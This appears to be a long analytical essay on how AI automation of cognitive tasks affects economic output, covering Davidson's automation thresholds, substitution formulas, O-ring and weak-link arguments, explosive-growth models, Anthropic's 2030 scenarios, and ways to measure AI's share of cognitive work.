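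The best evidence Cunningham and colleagues have puts the actual gain in engineers' productivity at no more than about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clearly measurable benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the gain would have to be more than ninefold.

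The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest rate the paper cites, and research effort still grows threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% would then be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A note from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, shares two authors with the paper. It calls the calculation "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

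The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Early gains may have added almost nothing to research and recent ones much more, so the current figure could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues report that in Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, an April 2026 model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

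But an acceleration may not last. For example, if the low-level code that runs on chips already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed by improving it. Further progress then depends on parts of the research that AI hasn't improved, or on scarce chips for experiments. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that such friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more AI agents also adds repetition and waste.

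No particular share of automated research therefore marks the point at which progress becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues this using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in later systems. The number could exceed 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress could also be fast without it exceeding 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. Anthropic's 26% and Sarma and colleagues' 50% are useful as warnings, but neither shows whether the loop sustains itself.

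Even if the acceleration in AI research sustains itself, AI might not become able to perform 100% of cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to most employers. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It might improve quickly in those fields but slowly at managing people or advising clients, for which good training data may be scarce. Davidson's model can't easily represent this, because a single quantity, effective compute, determines what AI can do in research and everywhere else. If broad abilities improve slowly, the time between his thresholds could be long even after AI has taken over its own development. It could still be short if the faster research produced a way for AI to learn from very few examples, because AI could then learn work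 for which data are scarce.

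## What partial automation does to economic output

The same increase in the share of tasks AI does can have a small or a very large effect on output, depending on how much work is left for people. By Davidson's simple formula, if AI only keeps pace with people, going from no tasks to 20% of them raises output by a quarter, but going from 75% to 95% raises it fivefold. Economists disagree about how much of this increase would happen in practice, because some of the remaining work may be very hard to expand.

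### Fewer tasks for the same people

If an economy has 100 people split evenly among five equally important tasks, 20 work on each. When AI automates one task, the 20 people who did it spread evenly across the other four, so each of those tasks has 25 people and 25% more of it gets done. If AI also does 25% more of its own task than people did, the economy produces 25% more of everything. In general, if AI automates a share *x* of tasks, output rises to at least 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) times its earlier level.

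AI could do far more of its task than that, but the extra work is worth less and less unless people can do more of the other tasks too. A firm that can draft a million contracts a day still needs someone to negotiate them. Davidson describes how well one task can make up for another with a substitution parameter, and his best guess for it is −0.5. With that value, the calculation has three steps:

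1. For each task, take the amount done as a multiple of the earlier amount, and divide 1 by its square root.
2. Average the results over all tasks.
3. Divide 1 by the square of that average.

The four tasks that people still do each stand at 1.25, which gives 0.894. If AI does an unlimited amount of the fifth task, that task adds nothing to the average, so the average is 0.8 × 0.894, or about 0.716. Output is then 1.95 times its earlier level. For any share *x* of tasks automated, the same steps give a maximum output of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)<sup>3</sup> times the earlier level. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same upper limit in a form that allows for other values of the parameter.

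| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI keeps pace with people | Output if AI does unlimited work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The effect of partial automation depends on the share of tasks still left to people, because they divide their effort among those tasks. Automating the first half of all tasks lets people put twice as much effort into each of the others. Automating half of what remains, which brings the total to 75%, doubles their effort per task again with only half as many newly automated tasks. The last few tasks to be automated therefore have the largest effect. At 100%, the formula would divide by zero because no tasks are left for people. Human work then no longer limits output, which in Davidson's simple version rises in proportion to the number of AI systems the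 world can run.

The upper limit is very sensitive to the substitution parameter. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a study of how easily machines replace workers in the American economy, which implies values from about −1.2 to −0.14. Across that range, the upper limit for 50% automation rises from about 3.6 to more than 200 times. The study measured how machines substitute for labour in general, which may differ from how one task substitutes for another. The lower limit doesn't depend on the parameter, so it is the safer of the two.

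Even the lower limit assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over find equally productive work. If the 20 people in the example stayed idle and the others carried on as before, output would not rise until AI did more work than the 20 had done. With unlimited AI work, output would reach 1.56 times its earlier level instead of 1.95.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars or ten

World output is about $100 trillion a year, so the formula seems to imply that AI at the 20% threshold would add between $25 trillion and $95 trillion. Davidson separately estimates only about $10 trillion for the same threshold.

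Most of the difference comes from capital, the machines, buildings and equipment that people work with. The example with 100 people has no capital, so all output comes from their work. The $10 trillion estimate starts from the half of output that goes to workers. If the other half comes from capital, and the amount of capital stays the same, the three steps raise output by 11% to 36%, or $11 trillion to $36 trillion. Davidson's estimate is close to the bottom of that range.

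The lower figure better fits the moment when AI reaches the 20% threshold. At that point, by definition, AI can only just replace the people who do a fifth of cognitive work. The higher figures apply only if AI does many times as much of that work as people did, which would take more chips and more customers for the results. Allowing for physical work would lower all these figures.

### Cheap work and scarce work

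In the example with no capital, if AI does ten times as much of its task as people do of each remaining task, output rises to 1.68 times its earlier level. Another tenfold increase in AI's work raises output only to 1.86 times that earlier level. The automated task's share of all spending falls from 20% to 7% and then to about 2%, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. This Baumol effect makes AI's share of the economy a misleading measure of its importance.

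Computers have already followed this pattern. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now gives each of us 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. In the working-paper version, Jones (2026) explains that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. He calls these remaining steps weak links because they limit the whole process, and he thinks growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

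Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers, because an attacker has to break only one link to do a lot of damage. Jones's example is that someone could use AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Capital is a different kind of bottleneck, because even AI that can do every cognitive task needs equipment to work with. An unlimited number of AI engineers could redesign a car factory, but they could not make more cars than its machines can produce. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no additional capital would raise output about sixfold. This is less than the eightfold limit the simple formula gives when AI automates only half of all tasks, so the largest numbers in the table would also require much more capital.

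He guesses that research on computer hardware could go about 100 times as fast under the same conditions. If so, AI could transform chip design while most goods still couldn't be produced much faster without new factories. The limit on output would rise as people and AI built more equipment, so how long the limit lasted would depend on how quickly they could build.

### Work that is only as good as its worst part

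Davidson's formula measures how much of each task gets done. In some jobs, doing every task well matters more, because one mistake can ruin the rest of the work. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task. Suppose an accountant prepares tax returns by collecting the documents and working out the deductions. With ten hours a week for each task, she gets each right 90% of the time, so 81% of her returns are correct. Software can collect the documents, but gets them right only 88% of the time. Using it would give her twenty hours a week for the deductions. If she then got those right 98% of the time, 86% of her returns would be correct, an improvement even though the software is slightly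 worse than she is at collecting documents. If the software were right only 80% of the time, 78% of her returns would be correct, and she would do better without it.

Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Automating one task changes the benefit of automating others, so looking at each task separately can't show how AI will affect a job. An employer may sensibly automate nothing while AI steadily improves, then automate several tasks at once. Workers' income can also rise, because the tasks they keep become more valuable.

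They conclude that standard measures of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers it will displace when tasks depend on each other in this way. Davidson's thresholds also add up tasks, which makes them less useful for predicting output, though not wrong as measures of what AI could do. AI that could do 20% of the work in every job, but not quite reliably, might add very little if people had to check everything it did. If it did the same 20% well enough to give people more time for the hardest part of their work, it might add far more than the value of the tasks it did.

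The O-ring argument also implies a limit on what many copies of an AI system can achieve. A million copies that prepare tax returns quickly don't help a client whose return contains an error none of them can recognise. More copies can help only if some can check the others' work.

### Weak links in past and future growth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a model of tasks to estimate how much automation has already contributed to American growth. According to a summary of their talk at Markus' Academy (2026), an online economics lecture series, automation accounts for around half of that growth.

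They think the main benefit of automation comes after a machine takes over a task. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. At a difference of 3 points, a machine's productivity relative to a person doing the same task would be about 80% higher twenty years after the machine took over. The estimate is provisional. A draft abstract quoted a month earlier by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) put the difference at 5 points or more, using a slightly different comparison.

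If AI improves faster than earlier machines, its contribution to output could keep growing long after it reaches a given share of tasks. Today's AI might do a fifth of tasks about as well as people, and much better AI might do the same fifth a thousand times as fast, but both would count as 20% automation. Davidson's formula allows for this difference only through the distance between its two limits.

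Jones and Tonetti nevertheless expect weak links to limit growth for a long time. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where machines improve everywhere as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

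Both sides can accept that weak links exist, but they disagree about how quickly AI will replace them. Past automation involved machines that did some tasks well and couldn't do others at all, so it applies less to AI that can learn those other tasks. People who expect such AI soon should expect the weak links to matter for years rather than decades.

### The case for explosive growth

Full automation would remove the limit on growth that Growiec and Prettner describe, because companies could add workers by buying more equipment. Erdil and Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, argue that this could raise world economic growth above 30% a year.

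They support the argument with a standard model in which growth comes from capital and ideas. Suppose 1% more capital, including AI workers, raises output by *b*%, and a lasting 1% increase in research raises productivity by *r*%. Growth keeps accelerating if

*b* + *r* > 1

When *r* + *b* is above 1, extra output pays for more AI workers and more research, which together raise output by a larger percentage than before. Past data suggest that *r* is about 0.32, so any *b* above about 0.68 is enough. Land, energy or other inputs that are hard to expand could therefore limit output somewhat without preventing the acceleration.

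This reply to the bottleneck argument works only if *b* stays above 0.68 as the economy grows, and it might not. If land or energy is a true weak link, it will take a rising share of income as everything else becomes plentiful, and each additional machine will add less. The model shows that full automation could cause explosive growth, but it can't rule out another input replacing labour as the bottleneck.

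Erdil and Besiroglu also show that rapid growth is possible without any new ideas. If equipment that does one person's work costs about $15,000, and the economy saves a fifth of its output, the number of AI workers could grow quickly enough for output to rise by more than 30% a year. They based that cost on the figure Davidson used for the human brain, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At 10<sup>16</sup>, which some researchers think is more accurate, AI workers would cost ten times as much and explosive growth would be unlikely at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu expected chips to become much cheaper before AI could replace people, but they left out the cost of robots, which AI would need for physical work.

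Explosive growth might happen even while people still do some of the work. If AI did an unlimited amount of work on 90% of tasks, and the substitution parameter were −1, output would rise 100-fold. If that rise took ten years, growth would average about 58% a year, and if it took 17 years, the average would still exceed 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less reliable than their others. For instance, nobody knows what share of tasks would remain, and they estimated that all existing computing hardware could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

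They doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth, because governments would have so much to gain from allowing it. For decades England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and Parliament eventually gave up. This is weak evidence about AI, because AI depends on large data centres, which are harder to hide than blueprints. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

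Their argument concerns AI that can replace nearly all labour, while Davidson's 100% threshold covers only cognitive labour. If physical work made up a fifth of all tasks and people still did it, AI at the threshold would have automated 80% of tasks. Davidson's formula would then limit output to between 5 and 125 times its earlier level. Growth could be extremely fast for a while, but it would slow unless AI designed robots to do the physical work.

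### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published estimates of what partial automation might do to the American economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme change by the start of 2030, but doesn't estimate how likely each is. Its model includes weak links like those in Charles Jones's other work.

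The model divides workers into two groups. Managers, professionals, and sales and office staff hold 62.4% of jobs, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else does work that AI leaves alone. For each scenario, Korinek and colleagues choose how many tasks AI could affect, how often people actually use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it makes them. To a first approximation,

rise in productivity = labour's share of income × share of tasks AI could affect × share of that work for which people use AI × gain on each task

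In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. The gain of 0.45 is a logarithm, equivalent to making the work 57% more productive. The result is the same whether AI replaces workers or assists them, so the share of tasks that AI automates reflects only part of its effect on productivity. But automation also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital and encourages firms to invest more. Output in the substantial scenario rises by 8.3% rather than 3%, mostly because of this extra investment.

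| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers' tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive occupations' work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
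| Output compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

News reports differ on how much work AI does in the paper's scenarios. *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) says AI performs nearly a third of the economy's work in the extreme scenario. That matches the 30% in the table, which is almost half of the work in cognitive occupations. But Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) says AI performs half of all knowledge work in the substantial scenario, where the paper's figure is about a fifth. The mistake may come from counting all the work AI could affect in that scenario, which is 48% of the work in cognitive occupations, although people use AI for only two fifths of that.

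The model's results depend heavily on how much people use AI. As Anton Korinek told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults and put their answers into the model. The median respondent expected AI to do six of eight tasks as well as a professional by 2030, which implies that it could affect 44% of all workers' tasks, close to the extreme scenario. But the median respondent also expected people to use AI for only 40% of the work it could do. Across the 3,259 respondents who answered every question the model needed, the median increase in output was 8.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario.

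### Half of cognitive work for a third more output

In Davidson's formula, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of cognitive work and output is only 1.32 times what it would have been. The two results are much closer than they look, because "half" refers to different things and the models make different assumptions about the rest of the economy. We can change the formula's assumptions one at a time to match those of the scenario:

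| Assumption | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Davidson's formula with half of all tasks automated | 2 to 8 |
| AI does 30% of workers' tasks, since many people have other kinds of job | 1.43 to 2.9 |
| Tasks are harder to substitute for one another (a parameter of −1) | 1.43 to 2.0 |
| 40% of output comes from existing capital | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Extreme scenario | 1.32 |

The final range includes the scenario's result, although this is partly luck. In the scenario, AI is only 2.2 times as productive as people at its tasks, firms have to pay for the equipment it runs on, and many people who lose their jobs haven't found others by 2030, all of which reduce output. But the capital stock is also 56% larger than it would have been without AI, which raises output, while the formula's final range assumes no increase.

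The supply of capital is one of the most important uncertainties. Korinek and colleagues find that if investors were slow to provide more capital, output in the extreme scenario would rise by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI. If investors provided as much capital as firms wanted at the usual rate of return, AI would do the same share of tasks, but output would rise by 43% and the average wage by 30%.

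The gains are also uneven. In the main version of the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Because output is about a third larger, workers as a group still earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the owners of capital receive the entire gain. Tabarrok (2026) emphasises in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that a smaller share for workers need not mean a smaller income. He also thinks the losses within cognitive occupations would be easier to manage over ten years, because accountants could retire and young people could train as nurses instead.

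### Whether the extreme scenario is transformative

Annual growth of 15.4% would be unprecedented for the United States, and incomes per person would double about every five years if it lasted. This is about half of the 30% growth rate that Erdil and Besiroglu use to define explosive growth. Their definition also covers the whole world, and output elsewhere might grow more slowly.

The extreme scenario easily passes the productivity test proposed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which requires growth in total factor productivity to reach three to five times its historical average. In the model, that growth rises from 1% a year to 7.3% in the extreme scenario, but only to 2.3% in the substantial scenario, which fails the test. The fall in labour's share of income would probably also meet Trammell and Korinek's criterion, which requires a break in either long-run growth or the division of income.

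The extreme scenario is therefore transformative by some growth definitions but not by the strictest one. Whether it would match the industrial revolution is less clear, because that depends on what happened after 2030. Several decades of 15% growth would be enough, but an economy a third larger than expected would not be enough by itself.

In this model, growth comes almost entirely from people using AI for more tasks each year and from AI getting better at those tasks. Growth would slow once firms had automated all the cognitive work they could, unless AI kept improving or there was another source of growth. Robots that could do physical work might be one such source, but Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. AI-assisted research might be another. In the extreme scenario, it raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by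 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and its benefits take decades to accumulate. The model also doesn't let research improve AI itself, so Korinek and colleagues think it probably underestimates AI's effect on innovation.

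## A fixed list of tasks in a changing economy

Growth as fast as in the extreme scenario would change what people do for a living, but Davidson's percentages take no account of such changes. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his scale: people keep adding new tasks to the economy, and he expects AI to contribute to this. The objection goes like this:

1. The scale covers the cognitive tasks of 2020, weighted by their value in that year.
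2. By the time AI can do all of them, people will also be doing tasks that did not exist in 2020.
3. AI may be unable to do some of the new tasks.
4. AI could therefore reach 100% on the scale while people still did cognitive work that it could not do.

If the conclusion is right, it undermines the 100% threshold, at which human work is supposed to stop limiting output. If new tasks that only people could do made up a tenth of the economy by the time that threshold was reached, the true share of tasks automated would be 90%, and output could rise no more than 1,000-fold without more workers.

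### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The second premise has plenty of support. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish two effects of technology on the demand for workers. Displacement reduces demand, as machines take over tasks that people used to do. Reinstatement increases it, as new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. For example, software that matches invoices displaces an accounting firm's clerk, but the firm may then have good enough records to offer clients weekly cash-flow advice, and may hire someone to give it.

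Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe tasks directly, so they inferred both effects from workers' share of income in each American industry, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital. From 1947 to 1987 the two effects roughly cancelled out, at a little under 0.5% of labour demand a year each. From 1987 to 2017 displacement rose to about 0.7% a year and reinstatement fell to about 0.35%, so new tasks made up for only about half of the loss. But workers' share of income can also fall for other reasons, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices.

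David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and colleagues (2024) looked for new work more directly in *New Frontiers*. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the job titles people write on their census forms and adds new ones as they appear. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions to see when titles such as "wind turbine technician" were added, and estimated that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 did kinds of work added to the index since 1940.

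If this happened at a steady rate, about 1.2% of employment moved into new kinds of work each year. At that rate, 11% of workers would have jobs missing from a list made ten years earlier. In one of Davidson's central cases, AI can do nearly all the cognitive work of 2020 by 2044, and by then about a quarter of workers would have jobs missing from his list.

But a new job doesn't have to involve many new tasks. A wind turbine technician reads gauges, looks up faults and decides which part to replace, much as other mechanics did in 1940. Because Davidson divides work into the smallest possible pieces, most new jobs may be new combinations of tasks already on his list. However, jobs with old titles can also include new tasks, such as writing spreadsheet formulas, which no accountant did in 1940. The 60% figure therefore shows that work changes a great deal within a lifetime, but not how much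 of it a list of tasks would miss.

### The list of 1800

The problem is clearer over a longer period. Suppose someone had listed every task done in the United States in 1800 and weighted each by the labour it took. Roughly three quarters of American workers farmed then, and fewer than 2% do now, so farming's share of the workforce has fallen by about 97%. Machines explain only part of this fall, because better seeds and fertiliser also let each worker produce more. If machines do nine tenths of the farm work on the list, farming alone brings the automated share to about 68%. If they also do half of the remaining work, which includes spinning, weaving, sawing and hauling goods, about 80% of the work of 1800 has been automated.

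This estimate is rough, but a more careful one would probably also be high. Machines took over about 80% of the tasks on the list, and the descendants of people living in 1800 went to work in factories, hospitals and offices, often in jobs that nobody could have put on the list. Someone who knew the 80% figure in 1800 might have wrongly expected most people to have nothing left to do.

The percentage would have been a better guide to output. Output per person has risen perhaps fifteenfold worldwide since 1800, within the 5 to 125 times that Davidson's formula gives for 80% automation, though the range is so wide that the match is weak evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu also credit automation with a good part of the growth since the industrial revolution. They put the total rise in world output at 1,000 to 10,000 times, far above the roughly hundredfold increase in standard historical estimates.

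The test is harder to apply to cognitive work alone. A threshing machine replaced the worker's attention as well as his muscles, but no machine had to take over the decision of when to sow. One farmer now makes that decision for land that once needed dozens of farmers. The labour of making it has almost disappeared even though the task was not automated, so for cognitive tasks the figure could be well below 80%.

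### Adjusting the model for new tasks

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests a way to allow for new tasks. If forecasters expect many important tasks to appear that AI cannot do, they can lower the substitution parameter between tasks. They should also define AGI as AI that can do both the new tasks and the old ones.

Lowering the parameter makes automated tasks lose importance faster, much as the arrival of new work would. With half of all tasks automated, lowering it from −0.5 to −1 reduces the maximum rise in output from eightfold to fourfold. At 100% automation, no human tasks are left, so the adjustment has no such effect and new tasks have to enter the model through the definition of AGI.

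The critic who examined Davidson's code objects that this changes what the inputs mean. The computing power needed for AGI was a fixed number based on a known list of tasks. It would now depend on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, and therefore on the arrival date, which the model is supposed to predict. The list will have hardly changed if AGI arrives in five years, but if it takes forty, the forecaster must first imagine forty years of new occupations and estimate how hard each would be for AI.

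The critic compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship observed under one government policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour. Davidson's equations would have to hold for both the original meanings of the inputs and the new ones he gives them. The model has so many connected parts that it is hard to check whether the altered inputs still describe a possible future. The critic would rather say that the model doesn't apply to a world with many new tasks than try to make it fit.

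A forecaster could work around the circularity by guessing a date, estimating the tasks that would exist by then, running the model, and repeating with the new date until the model returned the date she had put in. But the result would then depend mostly on her guesses about future occupations, which she couldn't check with the model. The critic's objection therefore seems right about the forecast. It is weaker against the definition, because the idea of AI that can do all the cognitive work of its day is clear enough even if nobody can predict what that work will be.

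### Whether AI could learn the new tasks

It is better to question the third premise, that AI may be unable to do some new tasks, than to accept it as Davidson's adjustment does. Learning unfamiliar work was already part of many jobs in 2020. Employers paid trainees to learn new procedures, engineers to work out how new equipment behaved, and instructors to teach what the engineers had found. AI that could do all of this as well as a professional could probably learn a new occupation too. Workers could not then escape competition from AI by changing occupations, as farm workers could escape competition from the combine harvester by taking office jobs.

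Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar distinction when they consider why earlier technologies didn't speed up growth. Electricity, cars and computers changed how people live, but American output per person kept growing by about 2% a year. They accept this as a good reason to doubt that any particular invention, even fusion power, would cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can do most or all human tasks cheaply, because it would replace labour in general rather than help with one kind of work.

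The reply assumes that AI reaches 100% by becoming flexible, but it could also do so by accumulating specialised skills. Davidson thinks his model fits an AGI made up of many narrow systems better than a single general one. If thousands of systems each did one part of the 2020 list, developers might have to build another for every new task. But at 100%, some system would have to do the trainee's work, so it is hard to imagine a collection with no general ability to learn. Such a collection is much easier to imagine at 90%, when learning could be among the tasks not yet automated.

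AI must also learn new tasks quickly. Nobody has records of people doing a brand-new task, so AI that needs many examples will start at a disadvantage. If 1.2% of work is new each year and AI takes two years to learn it, people will always have about 2.4% of the work to themselves. If AI speeds up invention so much that 10% of work is new each year, the same delay leaves them with about 20%. New tasks could therefore keep people employed even if AI eventually learned them all.

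Finally, the reply depends on customers accepting AI in the new work. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that computers play chess better than any person, yet top players still earn money from tournaments because spectators want to watch people. They think 5% to 10% of current tasks may be like this. Baumol effects could increase the share of spending that goes to such work. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could still rise about eightfold even if a quarter of all tasks remained impossible for AI and other work was a poor substitute for them.

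These conditions make the objection much weaker against AI that learns as easily as people do than against AI with a long list of separate skills. A score of 100% on the tasks of 2020 would be good evidence that an AI learns that easily, but a test on work that appeared after 2020 would be better.

### Starting from one per cent or ten

The choice of list also affects where the scale begins. Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of AI and economic growth, inspired partly by Davidson's, in which the automated share starts at 10% in 2025, though users can choose any value from 5% to 20%. Two years of progress explain little of the difference, because most of the evidence for the 10% predates that progress.

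Part of the evidence is spending on computing, which rose from nothing to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s. Under the model's assumptions about how tasks combine and how much computation they need, this implies that computers were doing about 10% of tasks. A footnote in *GATE* instead describes the calculation as matching the share of output that goes to computing today. The difference matters because spending has grown. The paper estimates that major AI firms alone invested about $200 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.2% of world output.

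The other evidence comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose results *GATE* summarises as a net change of about 10% in the tasks people did between 1987 and 2017. This net figure is displacement minus reinstatement. Displacement alone, at 0.7% a year, adds up to about 21% over thirty years. The larger figure would arguably suit the model better, because the model's list of tasks never changes and there are no new tasks to subtract. Both figures also include automation by machines unrelated to AI.

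The 1% and the 10% therefore count different things:

| | Davidson, 2023 | GATE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the list | Cognitive tasks | All labour tasks |
| What does the work | AI | Computers, including older software |
| Main evidence | Size of the AI market | Past spending on computing and earlier automation |
| Starting share | Less than 1% | 10% |

Reading printed text shows why the choice of base year matters. *GATE* gives it as an example of one of the first tasks to be automated, and uses a neural network from the 1990s to estimate how much computation the easiest tasks need. Clerks once typed such text by hand, but few people still earned a living that way in 2020, so the task has little weight on Davidson's list. It would count as automated on a list from 1970. A recent base year therefore excludes most of what earlier machines achieved and puts the start of the scale close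 to zero.

The two methods also give very different results for similar spending. The top of Davidson's range for the AI market is about $100 billion, or 0.1% of world output. His quick check converts that sum into 0.2% of cognitive tasks, because he compares it with what people would earn for the work. In Epoch AI's model, a similar share of output implies 10% of all tasks, because work becomes cheap once computers do it. AI may therefore do more work than its sales suggest, which is a reason to be cautious about Davidson's "less than 1%". But the 10% depends on how much computation the easiest tasks need, which *GATE* allows to vary by a factor of 10,000.

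The automated share's starting value affects when it reaches 20%. With the model's default settings, the share begins to rise at about 10<sup>30.6</sup> FLOP of effective compute, then rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100% at 10<sup>36.5</sup>. If the share starts at 10%, it passes 20% at about 10<sup>31.2</sup> FLOP. If it starts at 1%, it passes 20% at about 10<sup>31.7</sup> FLOP, or about three times as much effective compute.

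### Other ways to count

A hypothetical economy of 100 equally paid workers shows what a different measure could fix. At first, 80 farm and 20 do other work. Machines then take over the work of 75 farmers, who move to jobs that are not on the original list. Later, AI becomes able to do half of those new jobs, but no employer has adopted it yet.

| | Share of the original list that machines can do | Share of people's current work that machines can do | People in paid work |
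|---|---|---|---|
| After machines take over farm work | 75% | 0% | 100 |
| After AI can do half of the new jobs | 75% | 37.5% | 100 |

The original list gives the same result before and after AI, because the new jobs aren't on it. Updating the weights every year solves this, and the measure rises from zero to 37.5%. But updating also removes past automation from the measure, since a task drops off the list once nobody earns money from it. If AI three times became able to do 15% of the work people were then paid to do, and employers adopted it fully each time, an updated measure would never pass 15%. The measure might then never reach the 20% threshold, even though AI had taken over 39% of the work people did at the start.

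Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, because people stop buying some goods and start buying others. They often compare each year only with the one before and link the results in a chain. A forecaster could do the same for automation by multiplying the shares of work that AI leaves to people. In the example, 85% of 85% of 85% is about 61%, which gives an automated share of 39%. The automated share would reach 100% only when AI could do everything people were doing at the time, including new tasks. But this method would require a survey of tasks and pay every year.

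In the United States of 1800, enslaved people and families on their own farms did much of the work without wages, so a list of tasks weighted by pay would leave out a large part of the economy. Weighting by hours would include this work but ignore differences in value, and a list from 1800 would still contain none of the jobs created since. Total hours are no better as a measure of automation, because people also work less when they retire earlier or stay longer in education.

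The simplest alternative is to look at what employers still pay people to do, which payroll records can help show without anyone having to define a task. If employers still pay people for large amounts of thinking that AI could not do, AI has not reached full automation, whatever its score on an old list. But payroll records reflect how AI is used rather than what it is able to do. In the invented economy, all 100 people are still in paid work after AI becomes able to do more than a third of their work, so payroll records would not reveal that ability in advance.

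Weights from 2020 should work reasonably well for the 20% threshold if AI reaches it within about a decade, when perhaps a tenth of workers would be in new kinds of jobs. For the 100% threshold, it makes more sense to count all the cognitive work that exists when AI reaches it, as Davidson's broader definition of AGI does. The two thresholds would then refer to different lists of tasks, so a forecast of the time between them would have to include the time AI needs to learn any work that has appeared since 2020.

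## How much cognitive work AI could do in 2026

Nobody has directly measured the share of cognitive work that AI could automate. That would require a list of the world's cognitive tasks in 2020, the pay for each, and a trial of AI on a representative sample of them. Researchers have instead measured what customers pay for AI, how good its work is on sample tasks, how many firms use it, and how long a task it can finish. Taken at face value, these measurements imply a share anywhere from 0.25% to 74%.

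### What customers pay

In 2023, Davidson compared the size of the AI market with the world's total pay and concluded that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. We can repeat the sum with newer figures. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If they are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year:

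$135 billion ÷ $50 trillion = 0.27%

Market estimates from 2023 ranged from 0.02% to 0.2%, so two companies now sell more than the highest estimate for the whole industry.

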